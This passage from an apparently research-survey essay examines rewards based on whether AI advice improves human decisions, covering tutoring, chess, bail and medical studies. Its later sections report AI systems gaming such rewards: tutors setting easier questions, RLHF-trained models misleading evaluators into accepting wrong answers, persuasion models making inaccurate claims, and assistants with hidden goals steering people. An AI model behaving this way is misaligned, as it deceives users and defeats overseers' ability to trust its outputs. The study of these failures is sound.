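where y is the predicted chance, r is GPT-4o's rating of the message as teaching (scaled from 0 to 1), and λ is 0.5 unless the developers choose otherwise. The rating takes into account whether the message identifies the error, gives a useful hint and avoids revealing the final answer.

Scarlatos and colleagues collected one message from a human tutor and others from three language models at each point in a set of mathematics dialogues. When two messages' scores differed by more than 0.1, they trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to make the higher-scoring message more likely and the other less likely. The trained tutor's messages had an average predicted chance of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o's and 0.45 for the human tutors'. GPT-4o gave the trained tutor's teaching nearly the same rating as its own.

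In one example of how the tutor did this, the student was working on a problem in which Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen. The student had to find Chloe's profit on 50 dozen but forgot to subtract the cost.

| Source of the message | What the student has to do next | Predicted chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | Try again, remembering the cost | 33% |
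| GPT-4o | Find the total profit, given the profit on half a dozen | 59% |
| Trained tutor | Divide $50 by 2 | 84% |

Scarlatos and colleagues found that the tutor raised its predicted scores mainly by setting more manageable tasks. That can be good teaching, and they note that the tasks usually required more than simple arithmetic. But it also shows a weakness in the reward, because a tutor that writes the question as well as the help can make a correct answer more likely by asking something easier. This wasn't possible in the text-detection task, where the post stayed the same whatever the hints. GPT-4o's rating discourages trivial questions to some extent, but a student who can divide 50 by 2 may still be unable to work out a profit alone.

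It is also unclear whether the predictions hold for real students. The dialogues come from MathDial, a dataset in which crowdworkers played the tutor and GPT-3.5 played the student. The student model's accuracy on this dataset therefore measures how well it predicts a language model's answers.

Two university students also ranked messages by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. On average they favoured the trained tutor, but their rankings barely agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance) and agreed about as little with the student model's. Human judges can't easily replace a test of what students do next. Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students the main limitation of their work.

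### Improving a simulated player's move

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a chess tutor on a task where it can't choose an easier question. The tutor sees a position and the wrong move a real player made there, then writes guidance. A simulated player reads the guidance and chooses a new move. The reward depends on how much better the new move is than the old one according to Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any person.

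Yang and colleagues built the simulated player by training a small language model on 100,000 records from 100 users of Lichess, an online chess site. Most records pair a position with the move the person played, which teaches the model to make human mistakes. In a test with 30 other players, a version of the model fitted to each player predicted that player's actual move 51% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right 23% of the time when the researchers asked it to imitate the same players.

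The remaining records teach the model to respond to guidance, but they don't contain real players' responses. A language model wrote the guidance, and the move that follows it is the one the engine recommends. These records therefore train the simulated player to find the best move after receiving guidance. Yang and colleagues report that it does so 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4, and treat the higher figure as better. A simulated player that always found the best move would score 100%, but no real player always finds it. The reward mostly measures whether the guidance contains enough information to identify a good move.

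Yang and colleagues then asked eight competitive chess players to rate guidance from three tutors, all of which began as the same model. The players did not know which tutor had written which guidance.

| How the tutor was trained | Free of misleading errors | Teaching (1–5) | Fit to a student who prefers questions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Reward with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
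| StudentSim reward | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The winning reward was the only one with two extra parts. One lowered the score if the guidance misdescribed the board, for example by placing a piece on the wrong square. The other checked whether the guidance followed the intended teaching style. The tutor's largest leads are on freedom from errors and fit to the student, which these two parts reward directly. It leads by only about 0.2 to 0.3 points on teaching quality, which neither part targets as directly.

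Yang and colleagues argue that all the improvements should be attributed to the simulated player, because the two extra parts are simple checks that read its internal representations, which a closed model like GPT-5.4 doesn't expose to outside developers. But an ordinary program can check whether there is a knight on f6, whichever model plays the student. To measure what the simulated player contributes, Yang and colleagues would need to train a tutor on its moves alone or add similar checks to the GPT-5.4 reward.

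The sample was also small. The percentages correspond to 67, 56 and 53 of 74 ratings, so the apparent harm from training with GPT-5.4 is a difference of three ratings. The experts judged the guidance but no learner used it, so the study doesn't measure whether anyone played better chess afterwards, even on the same position.

### Scores for good teaching

Other developers reward a tutor for how well it appears to teach. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a mathematics tutor through whole conversations with a simulated student. An AI judge scores each conversation on eight qualities, including accuracy, not giving away answers, asking guiding questions, adapting to the student and emotional support. If the tutor doesn't complete the lesson, all eight scores become zero.

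The simulated student has an explicit list of what it has mastered, which changes during the conversation. PEARL could have rewarded growth in that list, but its reward comes from the judge's scores. Rewarding growth might not be better, since that reward would depend on the simulation's own rules for when a student learns something.

Training raised the tutor's average score from 69.1 to 84.2 out of 100, as graded by a separate AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its score for not giving away answers rose from 41.1 to 76.5. Gemini graded the same eight qualities that the training rewarded, so the gains show that the tutor learned to teach in the intended style, but not what a student would learn from it. Chang and colleagues also asked teachers to compare tutors without knowing which was which.

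Adak and colleagues classify 88 studies by the strongest evidence each one provides. They don't count how many tutors train on a student's predicted next answer, but their coding of individual studies lets readers pick out the 15 that trained a tutor or optimised its choices.

| Strongest evidence | All 88 studies | The 15 with training or optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Single components or responses | 12 | 1 |
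| Quality of teaching | 49 | 9 |
| Behaviour or success during the task | 17 | 4 |
| Measured learning in real students | 9 | 1 |
| Transfer to new material, or delayed retention | 1 | 0 |

Scarlatos and colleagues' tutor is one of the four in the third row, so next-answer correctness is only one of several substitutes for learning. Ratings of teaching quality appear to be more common. Many of the 88 studies did not set out to show that students learned anything, so the table is not a list of failures. But the 15 studies in the right-hand column all tried to improve a tutor, and only one checked whether real students learned more.

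### Training with real students

An AI tutor can be trained on conversations with real students without being rewarded for what they learn. *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that chooses among 20 sets of instructions for an AI tutor, depending on the subject and topic. The system trained first on simulated students, then kept learning from live conversations with Dutch high-school students. Its reward was still a score from an AI model, which checked each conversation for 14 features of good tutoring.

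Exercise results would have been the preferred measure, but students often skip the exercises after talking to the tutor. In a trial with 359 students and 656 conversations, 19.1% of conversations led to exercises when the system used the instructions it estimated to be best, compared with 19.6% under the tutor's usual instructions. The rate was 28.1% when the system varied its choices at random, but that difference was not statistically significant.

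The one study in the table that trained a system and measured learning is Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Hamsa and Osbert Bastani worked on this one as well. Students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python course with an AI chatbot that avoided giving answers until they had made a real effort. An algorithm chose their practice problems in three steps:

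1. Before each module, it estimates the student's current level, the highest level they could reach and how fast they learn. A model trained on an earlier pilot study provides the first estimate.
2. After each problem, it revises the estimate. A language model tells it how many serious attempts the student needed and whether their questions to the chatbot showed an effort to understand or just a search for the answer.
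3. It simulates many possible sequences of upcoming problems, each at one of four levels of difficulty. It finds the sequence that leads to the best predicted performance, gives the student the first problem in it, and then plans again.

Chung and colleagues randomly assigned half the students to this algorithm and half to a fixed sequence that went from easy to hard. At the end of the course, students took a written exam in person, without AI. Those assigned to the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile. Chung and colleagues say that some estimates equate this with 6 to 9 months of schooling, but that is hard to take literally because the course lasted only five months.

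This is stronger evidence of learning than a simulated student or an AI judge can provide. However, both groups had the same chatbot, so the trial shows that choosing problems well helps but doesn't test whether the chatbot does. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students, leaving out those who dropped out, those suspected of cheating and some whose course wasn't comparable. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. The analysis also suggests that the algorithm worked by keeping students more engaged, but this is less certain than the exam result because the trial did not vary engagement at random.

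The researchers used the exam to test the algorithm, not to train it. The algorithm chose problems to maximise the performance its model predicted, and the researchers had set that model's parameters using data from real students in the pilot. HD-RL was trained in a similar way, but it wrote free text, while Chung and colleagues' algorithm only chose a level of difficulty.

Buçinca and colleagues came closer to rewarding understanding directly. They trained their exercise-advice policy on real people's answers to later questions without help, but those questions came in the same short session, and learning proved harder to improve than accuracy. None of the 15 studies that Adak and colleagues coded as training or optimising a tutor tested delayed retention or used it as a reward. Their survey leaves out most older tutoring systems, which chose among teaching moves written by experts, so it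 can't rule out that someone has trained a system this way. For advisers that write their own text, there is no example so far of training on what real people still understand weeks later.

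## What does the reward cost, and how noisy is it?

A human-uplift reward needs at least one human decision, and a single decision is weak evidence of whether the advice helped. Someone who gets a case right may have learned from the advice, known the answer already or guessed. The benefit of good advice can be detected only by averaging over many decisions, each of which takes someone's time.

### How many decisions a comparison takes

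Suppose people are right 55% of the time with one adviser and 60% of the time with another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it exists (80% power), and only a 5% chance of reporting one if it doesn't (the 5% level). With separate people for each adviser, the number of independent decisions needed per group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

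where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and level. That gives about 1,530 decisions per group. Telling 60% from 61% takes about 37,500, because n depends on the square of the difference.

Training has to compare candidate outputs as well as finished advisers. Suppose the true share of readers who answer correctly varies between sets of hints for the same post, with a standard deviation of 10 points. One reader's answer is either right or wrong, so it has a standard deviation of about 49 points. The variance of the noise is then 24 times the variance of the differences training is meant to detect, and averaging the answers of 24 readers per set would make the two equal. With 24 readers each, the roughly 27,000 sets of hints in HD-RL's training would have needed about 650,000 decisions, around 30 times as many as its developers collected. Training can work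 with noisier rewards because the errors average out over many updates, but then it needs more updates.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) paid people $5 to answer 13 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with a chatbot's help, plus 10 cents per correct answer, or roughly 45 cents an answer in total. At that rate, before any platform fees, distinguishing 55% accuracy from 60% costs about $1,400, distinguishing 60% from 61% costs about $34,000, and 650,000 decisions cost about $290,000.

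A verifiable reward has almost none of these costs. A program can score an AI's answer at once, and it gives the same answer the same score every time. Chang and colleagues collected about 119,000 answers by testing their two chatbots alone, 50 times on each of 396 questions with each of three methods, compared with 7,336 conversations with people. HD-RL's reward also requires a known correct answer, so human decisions are an extra cost on top of the labels.

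A cheap and repeatable reward can still measure the wrong thing. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop. A program marks each conversation as a pass or a failure by comparing the final state of a database with the expected one. Of the conversations marked as failures, the participants judged 70.6% successful. Of those marked as passes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. These results don't show which measure was more accurate, because the participants may have been wrong in some cases and later audits found errors in the benchmark.

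### Where the noise comes from

The formula assumes independent decisions, but decisions by the same person are correlated. Someone who is good at spotting AI-written text tends to be right on most posts. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of decisions is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 1,530 becomes about 2,900.

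Differences between cases also add noise. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) collected 600 responses in each of four groups, but all of them concerned the same ten medical scenarios. If the effect of advice varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over ten scenarios estimates the effect for medical problems in general with a standard error of about 3 points, however many people take part.

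Both problems affect the HD-RL trial. Its confidence interval for the best adviser comes from 2,488 decisions but is as wide as one from about 870 independent decisions. The reported statistics imply that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points between HD-RL and the next best adviser, and the observed difference was 8.6 points. A developer would need a far larger trial to tell whether next month's version was 2 points better.

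People also improve with practice. In the same trial, each extra question raised accuracy by about 0.2 points, or 2 points over ten questions. That is about 40% of the 5-point difference in the first example, so an adviser that people happened to use later in a session would look better than it was.

Inattention shrinks the measured differences between advisers. If a fifth of answers are coin flips, accuracies of 55% and 60% become 54% and 58%, and the number required per group rises from 1,530 to about 2,400. Chang and colleagues included an attention check, which over 99% of participants passed, but passing one question doesn't prove that someone read every piece of advice. They also paid the bonus partly to make people care about being right.

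When results take a long time to arrive, people drop out, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. The feedback also goes out of date, because the developers may have changed the adviser several times by then.

### When one decision hides the outcome

In many important decisions, the outcome that would show who was right can be observed only if one particular option is chosen. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and more data of the same kind won't solve it.

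Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, addressed this problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to impose cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, and its recommendation.

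Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the person would commit a new crime on a signature bond, and a signature bond as correct otherwise. When a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Unnecessary bail therefore can't be identified, and the judge's accuracy is unknown both with and without the scores.

The difference between the two can still be estimated. Random assignment means that the share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond is the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the judge gives more of those people a signature bond in one group, the judge must be imposing unnecessary bail on fewer of them. Here are invented numbers for 1,000 people in each group:

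| | Without scores | With scores | Can researchers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (error) | 200 | 190 | Yes |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 600 | 620 | Yes |
| Cash bail, would have committed a crime | 100 | 110 | No |
| Cash bail, would not have (error) | 100 | 80 | No |

Per 1,000 cases, visible errors fall by 10 and visible good releases rise by 20. Unnecessary bail must therefore have fallen by 20, so errors fall by 30 in total. Researchers can work this out from the two visible rows alone.

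The same reasoning gives a training reward. Each case scores +1 for a signature bond with no new crime, −1 for a signature bond followed by a new crime, and 0 for cash bail. Advice that raises the average reward lowers the error rate by the same amount. But the reward is noisy. In the example without risk scores, its variance is 0.64, compared with 0.21 if researchers could see errors directly, so it takes about three times as many cases to reach the same precision. Adjusting for what is known about each case, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did, can recover some of the lost precision.

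The method assumes that the scores affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision, which would be false if the judge told defendants their scores. It also assumes that seeing scores in some cases doesn't change the judge's decisions in others. If the judge learned from the scores and applied the lesson to cases without them, the scores would look less useful than they were. The definition of a correct decision also ignores whether cash bail would have prevented the crime.

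In 1,891 cases, the scores did not significantly change the judge's error rate, the rate of release followed by new crime, or the rate of unnecessary bail. But seeing the recommendation did change decisions, raising agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it, and in about a quarter when the judge had. These interim data cover around 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method rather than a final result.

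They also compared the judge's decisions with the recommendation alone. The judge made every decision in the trial, so they could only calculate the highest and lowest error rates consistent with the data. Even so, following the recommendation every time would clearly have led to more unnecessary bail. The best rule they found for when to show the scores would show them only in a few high-risk cases. It lowered the estimated error rate by about one percentage point, too little for a trial of this size to confirm.

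### Ways to reduce the noise

If the same person answers a case before and after seeing the advice, differences between people and between cases largely cancel out, because only changed answers count. If advice corrects 10% of answers and spoils 5%, about 470 before-and-after pairs are enough to detect the 5-point improvement. Comparing two separate groups would take 1,530 decisions in each.

This assumes that answering first doesn't affect how people use the advice. Chang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B with people who answered first and people who went straight to the chatbot. On its own, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. The gap shrank to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and to 5 among those who answered first. With only about 1,460 conversations for each combination of chatbot and arrangement, the difference between 9 and 5 could be due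 to chance. But if it is real, the answer-first design, though more precise, understates how much the choice of chatbot matters to people who don't think about the question first.

People can also use two advisers in turn on different cases. Randomizing the order spreads the effect of practice evenly between the advisers, but it doesn't remove habits carried over from the first to the second. For example, someone who has just caught one adviser in several mistakes may distrust the other.

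When separate groups are unavoidable, researchers can adjust statistically for differences between them. Shu and colleagues used a model that gives each participant a level of skill and each post a level of difficulty, then estimates the adviser's effect on top of both. The adjustment lowered HD-RL's accuracy from 65.6% to 63.7%. The model assumes that these effects add up on the log-odds scale and that skill and difficulty follow bell curves. It doesn't remove the bias that arises when different kinds of people drop out of different groups, and the 2,488 decisions still can't be treated as independent.

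An early outcome can stand in for a late one, such as a quiz at the end of a lesson for an exam at the end of the year. This is safe only if the adviser affects the late outcome entirely through the early one, and the relation between the two is the same for every adviser. Both conditions can fail badly. In the Turkish mathematics trial, the tutor version greatly raised practice scores but not later test scores. In Dane County, agreement with the recommendation could be measured on the day of the hearing, and it rose without a detectable improvement in accuracy. Developers can periodically check an early outcome against the late one, but each new kind of adviser may need a new check.

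Pooling treats everyone's decisions as draws from one population. Shu and colleagues had only 3.9 decisions on average for each pair of post and hints, too few for more than a very rough estimate for any single pair, so they had to learn from what different people did with different pairs. A pooled reward does not depend on who benefits. If advice helps the 80% of readers who are beginners by 10 points and harms the 20% who are experts by 10, the average gain is 6 points, and training will favour that advice even if the developers built the adviser for experts. Separate rewards for the two groups would fix this but would leave fewer decisions for each.

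A reader model reduces cost and noise the most. Once developers have fitted it, it can score millions of outputs and gives the same output the same score. But it replaces random error with systematic error. Random errors in human decisions average out over training, whereas a reader model that overrates a certain kind of hint by 5 points will do so every time, and the adviser will learn to write more hints of that kind.

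### How closely simulated users match real ones

Some errors in a simulation are harmless in training. If a simulated reader is 20 points too accurate with every piece of advice, it still ranks the advice correctly. But a simulated reader with the right average accuracy is useless if it responds to the wrong features of the advice. Studies that compare overall success rates are therefore only a partial test of whether a simulation is suitable for training.

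Chang and colleagues used correlation, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well simulated users predict which questions real people get right with a chatbot's help. For comparison, they also used the chatbot's accuracy alone as the prediction.

| Prediction of people's assisted accuracy | With GPT-4o | With Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's accuracy alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, not trained on people | 0.41 | 0.39 |
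| Simulated user from an earlier study | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without human data, simulating a conversation was no better than leaving the user out, and usually worse. The main problem was that simulated users made too few mistakes. Training on real conversations helped, but with the weaker chatbot it raised the correlation by only 0.04 over using the chatbot's own accuracy. The trained simulation was still off by 15 to 17 points on an average question. Some of that error is noise in the human data, which average fewer than ten conversations for each pairing of question and chatbot.

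The medical study by Bean and colleagues found a wider gap. In 2024, 1,298 people in the UK read scenarios about someone with symptoms, then named possible conditions and chose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers then repeated the experiment using language models to simulate the people who consulted chatbots.

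Simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real users. They chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for real users. They also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated users scored 10 points higher on the course of action, real users scored only about 2 to 3 points higher, and the two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. These estimates are uncertain because there were ten scenarios per chatbot, but in 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the simulated users chose the right action either every time or never, which real people don't do.

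The error matters because people with a chatbot were worse at naming conditions than people who used their usual sources, so the real uplift was negative. A developer could not have learned this from the simulated users' scores.

Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages. Just 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated users also tended to give all the details at the start and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake.

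Better models don't reliably fix this. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, Zhou and colleagues found no dependable link between a model's general ability and its resemblance to people. Four models built to imitate users or human behaviour did no better. In a small test, the researchers told a simulated customer how simulations were known to differ from people and instructed it to adjust its behaviour. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

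Their participants were also playing a part, so even the human figures may overstate how cooperative real people are. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated user can't decline the goal it was given. Real people can ignore an adviser or stop using it, and a reward computed from simulated readers who always finish the task won't count people who leave.

*Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025), a study of AI systems that refer patients to hospital departments, reports a more favourable result. Three physicians played patients, and their conversations were similar to those of patients simulated by GPT-4o. The comparison between AI systems also changed little when another model replaced GPT-4o as the simulator. But physicians know which symptoms matter, and patients may not. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations with members of the public, and 16 began with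 a message that left out necessary information. Getting similar results from two simulators also doesn't show that either resembles a real patient.

None of these studies tests a reader model like HD-RL's, which predicts one decision about a fixed text and doesn't hold a conversation. That is an easier task, and HD-RL's model learned it from thousands of human decisions. The evidence is strongest against the cheapest option, a language model prompted to act like a person. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

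### Where the signal is affordable

The reward is cheapest to measure for short decisions with known answers that many people can make. Spotting AI-written posts is close to ideal, because the developers know who wrote each post, each decision is quick, and volunteers will do it unpaid. Labelling toxic messages against an agreed standard and solving school exercises have similar advantages, as long as the aim is a better answer now rather than better understanding weeks later.

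Running a study with medical scenarios costs more than the participants' fees alone. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, but they also needed three doctors to write the ten scenarios and agree on the right course of action, and four more to list the relevant conditions. Testing an adviser meant for specialists would require specialists as participants. Telling 90% accuracy from 91% takes about 13,500 decisions per group. At ten minutes a case, one comparison between two groups would take 4,500 hours of expert time.

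Spending more doesn't help when cases are too rare to supply enough decisions. A hospital that sees 200 patients a year with a particular condition would need about 15 years to collect the 3,060 decisions needed to distinguish 55% from 60%, and both the treatments and the adviser would have changed long before then. For many high-stakes judgements, such as whether to approve a merger or go to war, we also can't observe the outcome of the option not taken, and there are too few comparable cases to randomise. Developers could train an adviser on quick cases and then offer it for slow ones, but they would be assuming that what helps a volunteer judge a short post also helps an official weigh a decision over several months.

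## How could an adviser raise its score without informing anyone?

A human-uplift reward is based on whether the person's decision matches the correct answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and an adviser estimates that answer A has an 80% chance of being right. Depending on the advice, between 10% and 90% of readers will choose A. If 90% choose A, their expected accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If 10% choose A, it is 26%. The adviser therefore can't expect to gain by talking people into an answer that is probably wrong. It could gain that way under a preference reward, because people may like a good argument for a wrong answer.

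The score depends only on how many readers choose A, the right answer, and not on why they choose it. A false statement therefore raises the score as much as sound evidence if it moves the same number of readers to A.

### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the reward depends on what evaluators tend to approve. In one task, people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could read the passage and also saw a language model's answer with an argument for it. The researchers trained the model in two ways, using a reward that imitated either people's judgments of such arguments or users' choices on ChatbotArena, a website where people compare the outputs of two models.

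In another task, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. As a stand-in for human approval, the reward was based on whether the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
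| Judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| ChatbotArena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the model's answers and programs were barely more likely to be correct. The evaluators tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both times.

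The reading task is close to an advice task, and the evaluators' assisted accuracy is one minus their error rate. With the first reward, assisted accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, which is worse than guessing. However, Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as rejecting the AI's answer, so some of these errors were expressions of doubt. A reward for assisted accuracy would have penalised this change.

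They also trained models on true correctness. These models were right more often and misled people much less. But on the reading task, their arguments were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure, because the reward didn't depend on how well the models explained their answers.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward based on preferences collected after the outcome is known. Its chatbot knows the prices and features of three products, and customers have to ask it which one meets their requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The researchers trained one version on preferences that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation, and another on preferences given after a simulation had shown the customers how their purchase turned out.

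They tried both versions on 200 people in hypothetical shopping scenarios. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on the price.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
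| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing, but at the end of the conversation they were as satisfied as the others. The second method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. Exaggeration can raise a customer's expectations, but it can't improve the simulated television's screen. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot can't raise its score by causing them.

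In the trial, people who bought nothing received no further information, so this kind of feedback would not show whether a chatbot had talked people out of good purchases.

### Persuasion and factual accuracy

Experiments on political persuasion show what an AI does when its objective doesn't include truth. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK talked to language models that tried to change their opinions on 707 political issues. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a language model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most.

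With open models, this increased the change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but didn't detectably increase persuasion. So training on persuasive material doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but the method that made the models more persuasive did reduce it slightly.

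Instructions had a larger effect. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that false claims were mostly a side effect of making so many claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared skilled people with AI systems that were prompted, but not trained, to persuade. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The number of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that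 their partner had lied.

An adviser rewarded for correct decisions differs from these systems because its reward depends on the right answer. But the reward is based only on the decision. If a conversation contains 37 claims and ends in the right decision, any false claims among them don't lower the adviser's reward, and the reader probably won't notice them.

### Steering people without giving reasons

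In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) changed an AI's explanations but not its predictions. Participants judged people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether short texts were biased or toxic. They saw the AI's prediction and, for each feature or word, a number that supposedly showed how much it had contributed to that prediction.

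Li and Yin fitted a small network to the decisions of 272 people, then used it to choose numbers that would make a particular decision more likely. The numbers had to support the AI's prediction overall, but they contained no information about how the AI had reached it, because the method had no access to the AI model.

They first used the method to push people towards decisions biased by sex, race or political leaning. Compared with standard explanations, this made decisions significantly less fair by at least one measure on three of the four tasks. They then used it to push other people towards decisions likely to be correct, and accuracy rose significantly on three of the four tasks. In both cases, people found the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones.

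A reward for correct decisions would count the second use as a success, even though the explanations gave people no way to tell when the AI was wrong. Some of HD-RL's hints may work similarly, by revealing an answer through their wording.

The danger is that people would follow an error just as readily. Here are two hypothetical advisers, both giving advice to people who are right 70% of the time alone:

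| | Steers people | Gives reasons they can check |
|---|---|---|
| How often people follow it when it is right | 80% | 70% |
| How often people follow it when it is wrong | 75% | 30% |
| Uplift on familiar cases (adviser 90% accurate) | +16.3 | +16.4 |
| Uplift on unfamiliar cases (adviser 60% accurate) | −6.5 | +5.0 |

In the familiar cases, which come from the earlier example, only the adviser is right on 26 of 100 and only the person is right on 6. In the unfamiliar cases, only the adviser is right on 20 of 100 and only the person is right on 30. The reward barely distinguishes the two advisers on familiar cases, because neither is wrong often enough for the difference between them to matter.

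Developers can find the difference by deliberately giving people wrong advice on some test cases. Asking people whether the adviser is helpful is not enough. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical financial or emotional problems with an AI assistant. People switched to a harmful option in 42% of emotional scenarios when the assistant had a hidden harmful goal, and in 13% when it was neutral. In financial scenarios the figures were about 61% and 28%, although the paper's abstract gives the second as 36%. More than 86% of people in both types of scenario still described the assistant with the hidden goal as helpful.

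If developers also use these tests as a training reward, the adviser shouldn't write the wrong advice itself. It could score well by arguing badly whenever it was told to argue for a wrong answer, while remaining just as persuasive when it made its own mistakes.

### When the "truth" is someone's verdict

A reward for correct decisions is only as reliable as the answers that developers treat as correct. Suppose raters supplied those answers and got 10% of them wrong in predictable ways. Training would then favour an adviser that leads every reader to the raters' answers, which scores 100%, over one that leads every reader to the truth, which scores 90%.

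ComplLLM's toxicity study treated a majority vote as the truth. Li and Yin pushed people towards the output of a method that combines a person's judgment with the AI's prediction. The combined output was usually more accurate than either alone, but it was still an estimate.

Using a program as the judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Wen and colleagues, for example, used two simple automatic tests as a reward. One incorrect program produced after training passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote for it, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

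Developers can check a sample of the reference answers against a better source, such as a later biopsy or experts with no time limit, and see whether the adviser does worse where the two differ. This won't help if people disagree about the standard itself, as they may about toxicity. In that case, developers can only say whose standard they used and describe uplift as better agreement with it.

### Text that moves the reader model but not people

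A reader model makes mistakes, and training rewards the adviser for text that exploits them. For example, volunteers might rightly take a quoted typing error as a sign of a human author, and the reader model might learn from this that more quotations always make people more confident. The adviser could then raise its score by filling its hints with quotations of trivial errors that real readers would skip.

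In the 2025 persuasion experiments, choosing replies by their predicted effect did not reliably make them much more persuasive to people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it worked well with open models but added only 0.63 points on average with commercial ones. They suggest that the commercial models' replies may have varied too little for the choice to matter. Choosing the best of 12 or 20 drafts was also a fairly mild test of the reward model, because it exploits the model's mistakes much less than long training might.

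A new trial with people who didn't supply the training data can catch this failure if researchers score decisions against the correct answers. Wen and colleagues' evaluators hadn't supplied the data for the two reward models in the reading task, but they also approved of text that scored well on those models. A trial that measured only approval would therefore have shown an improvement.

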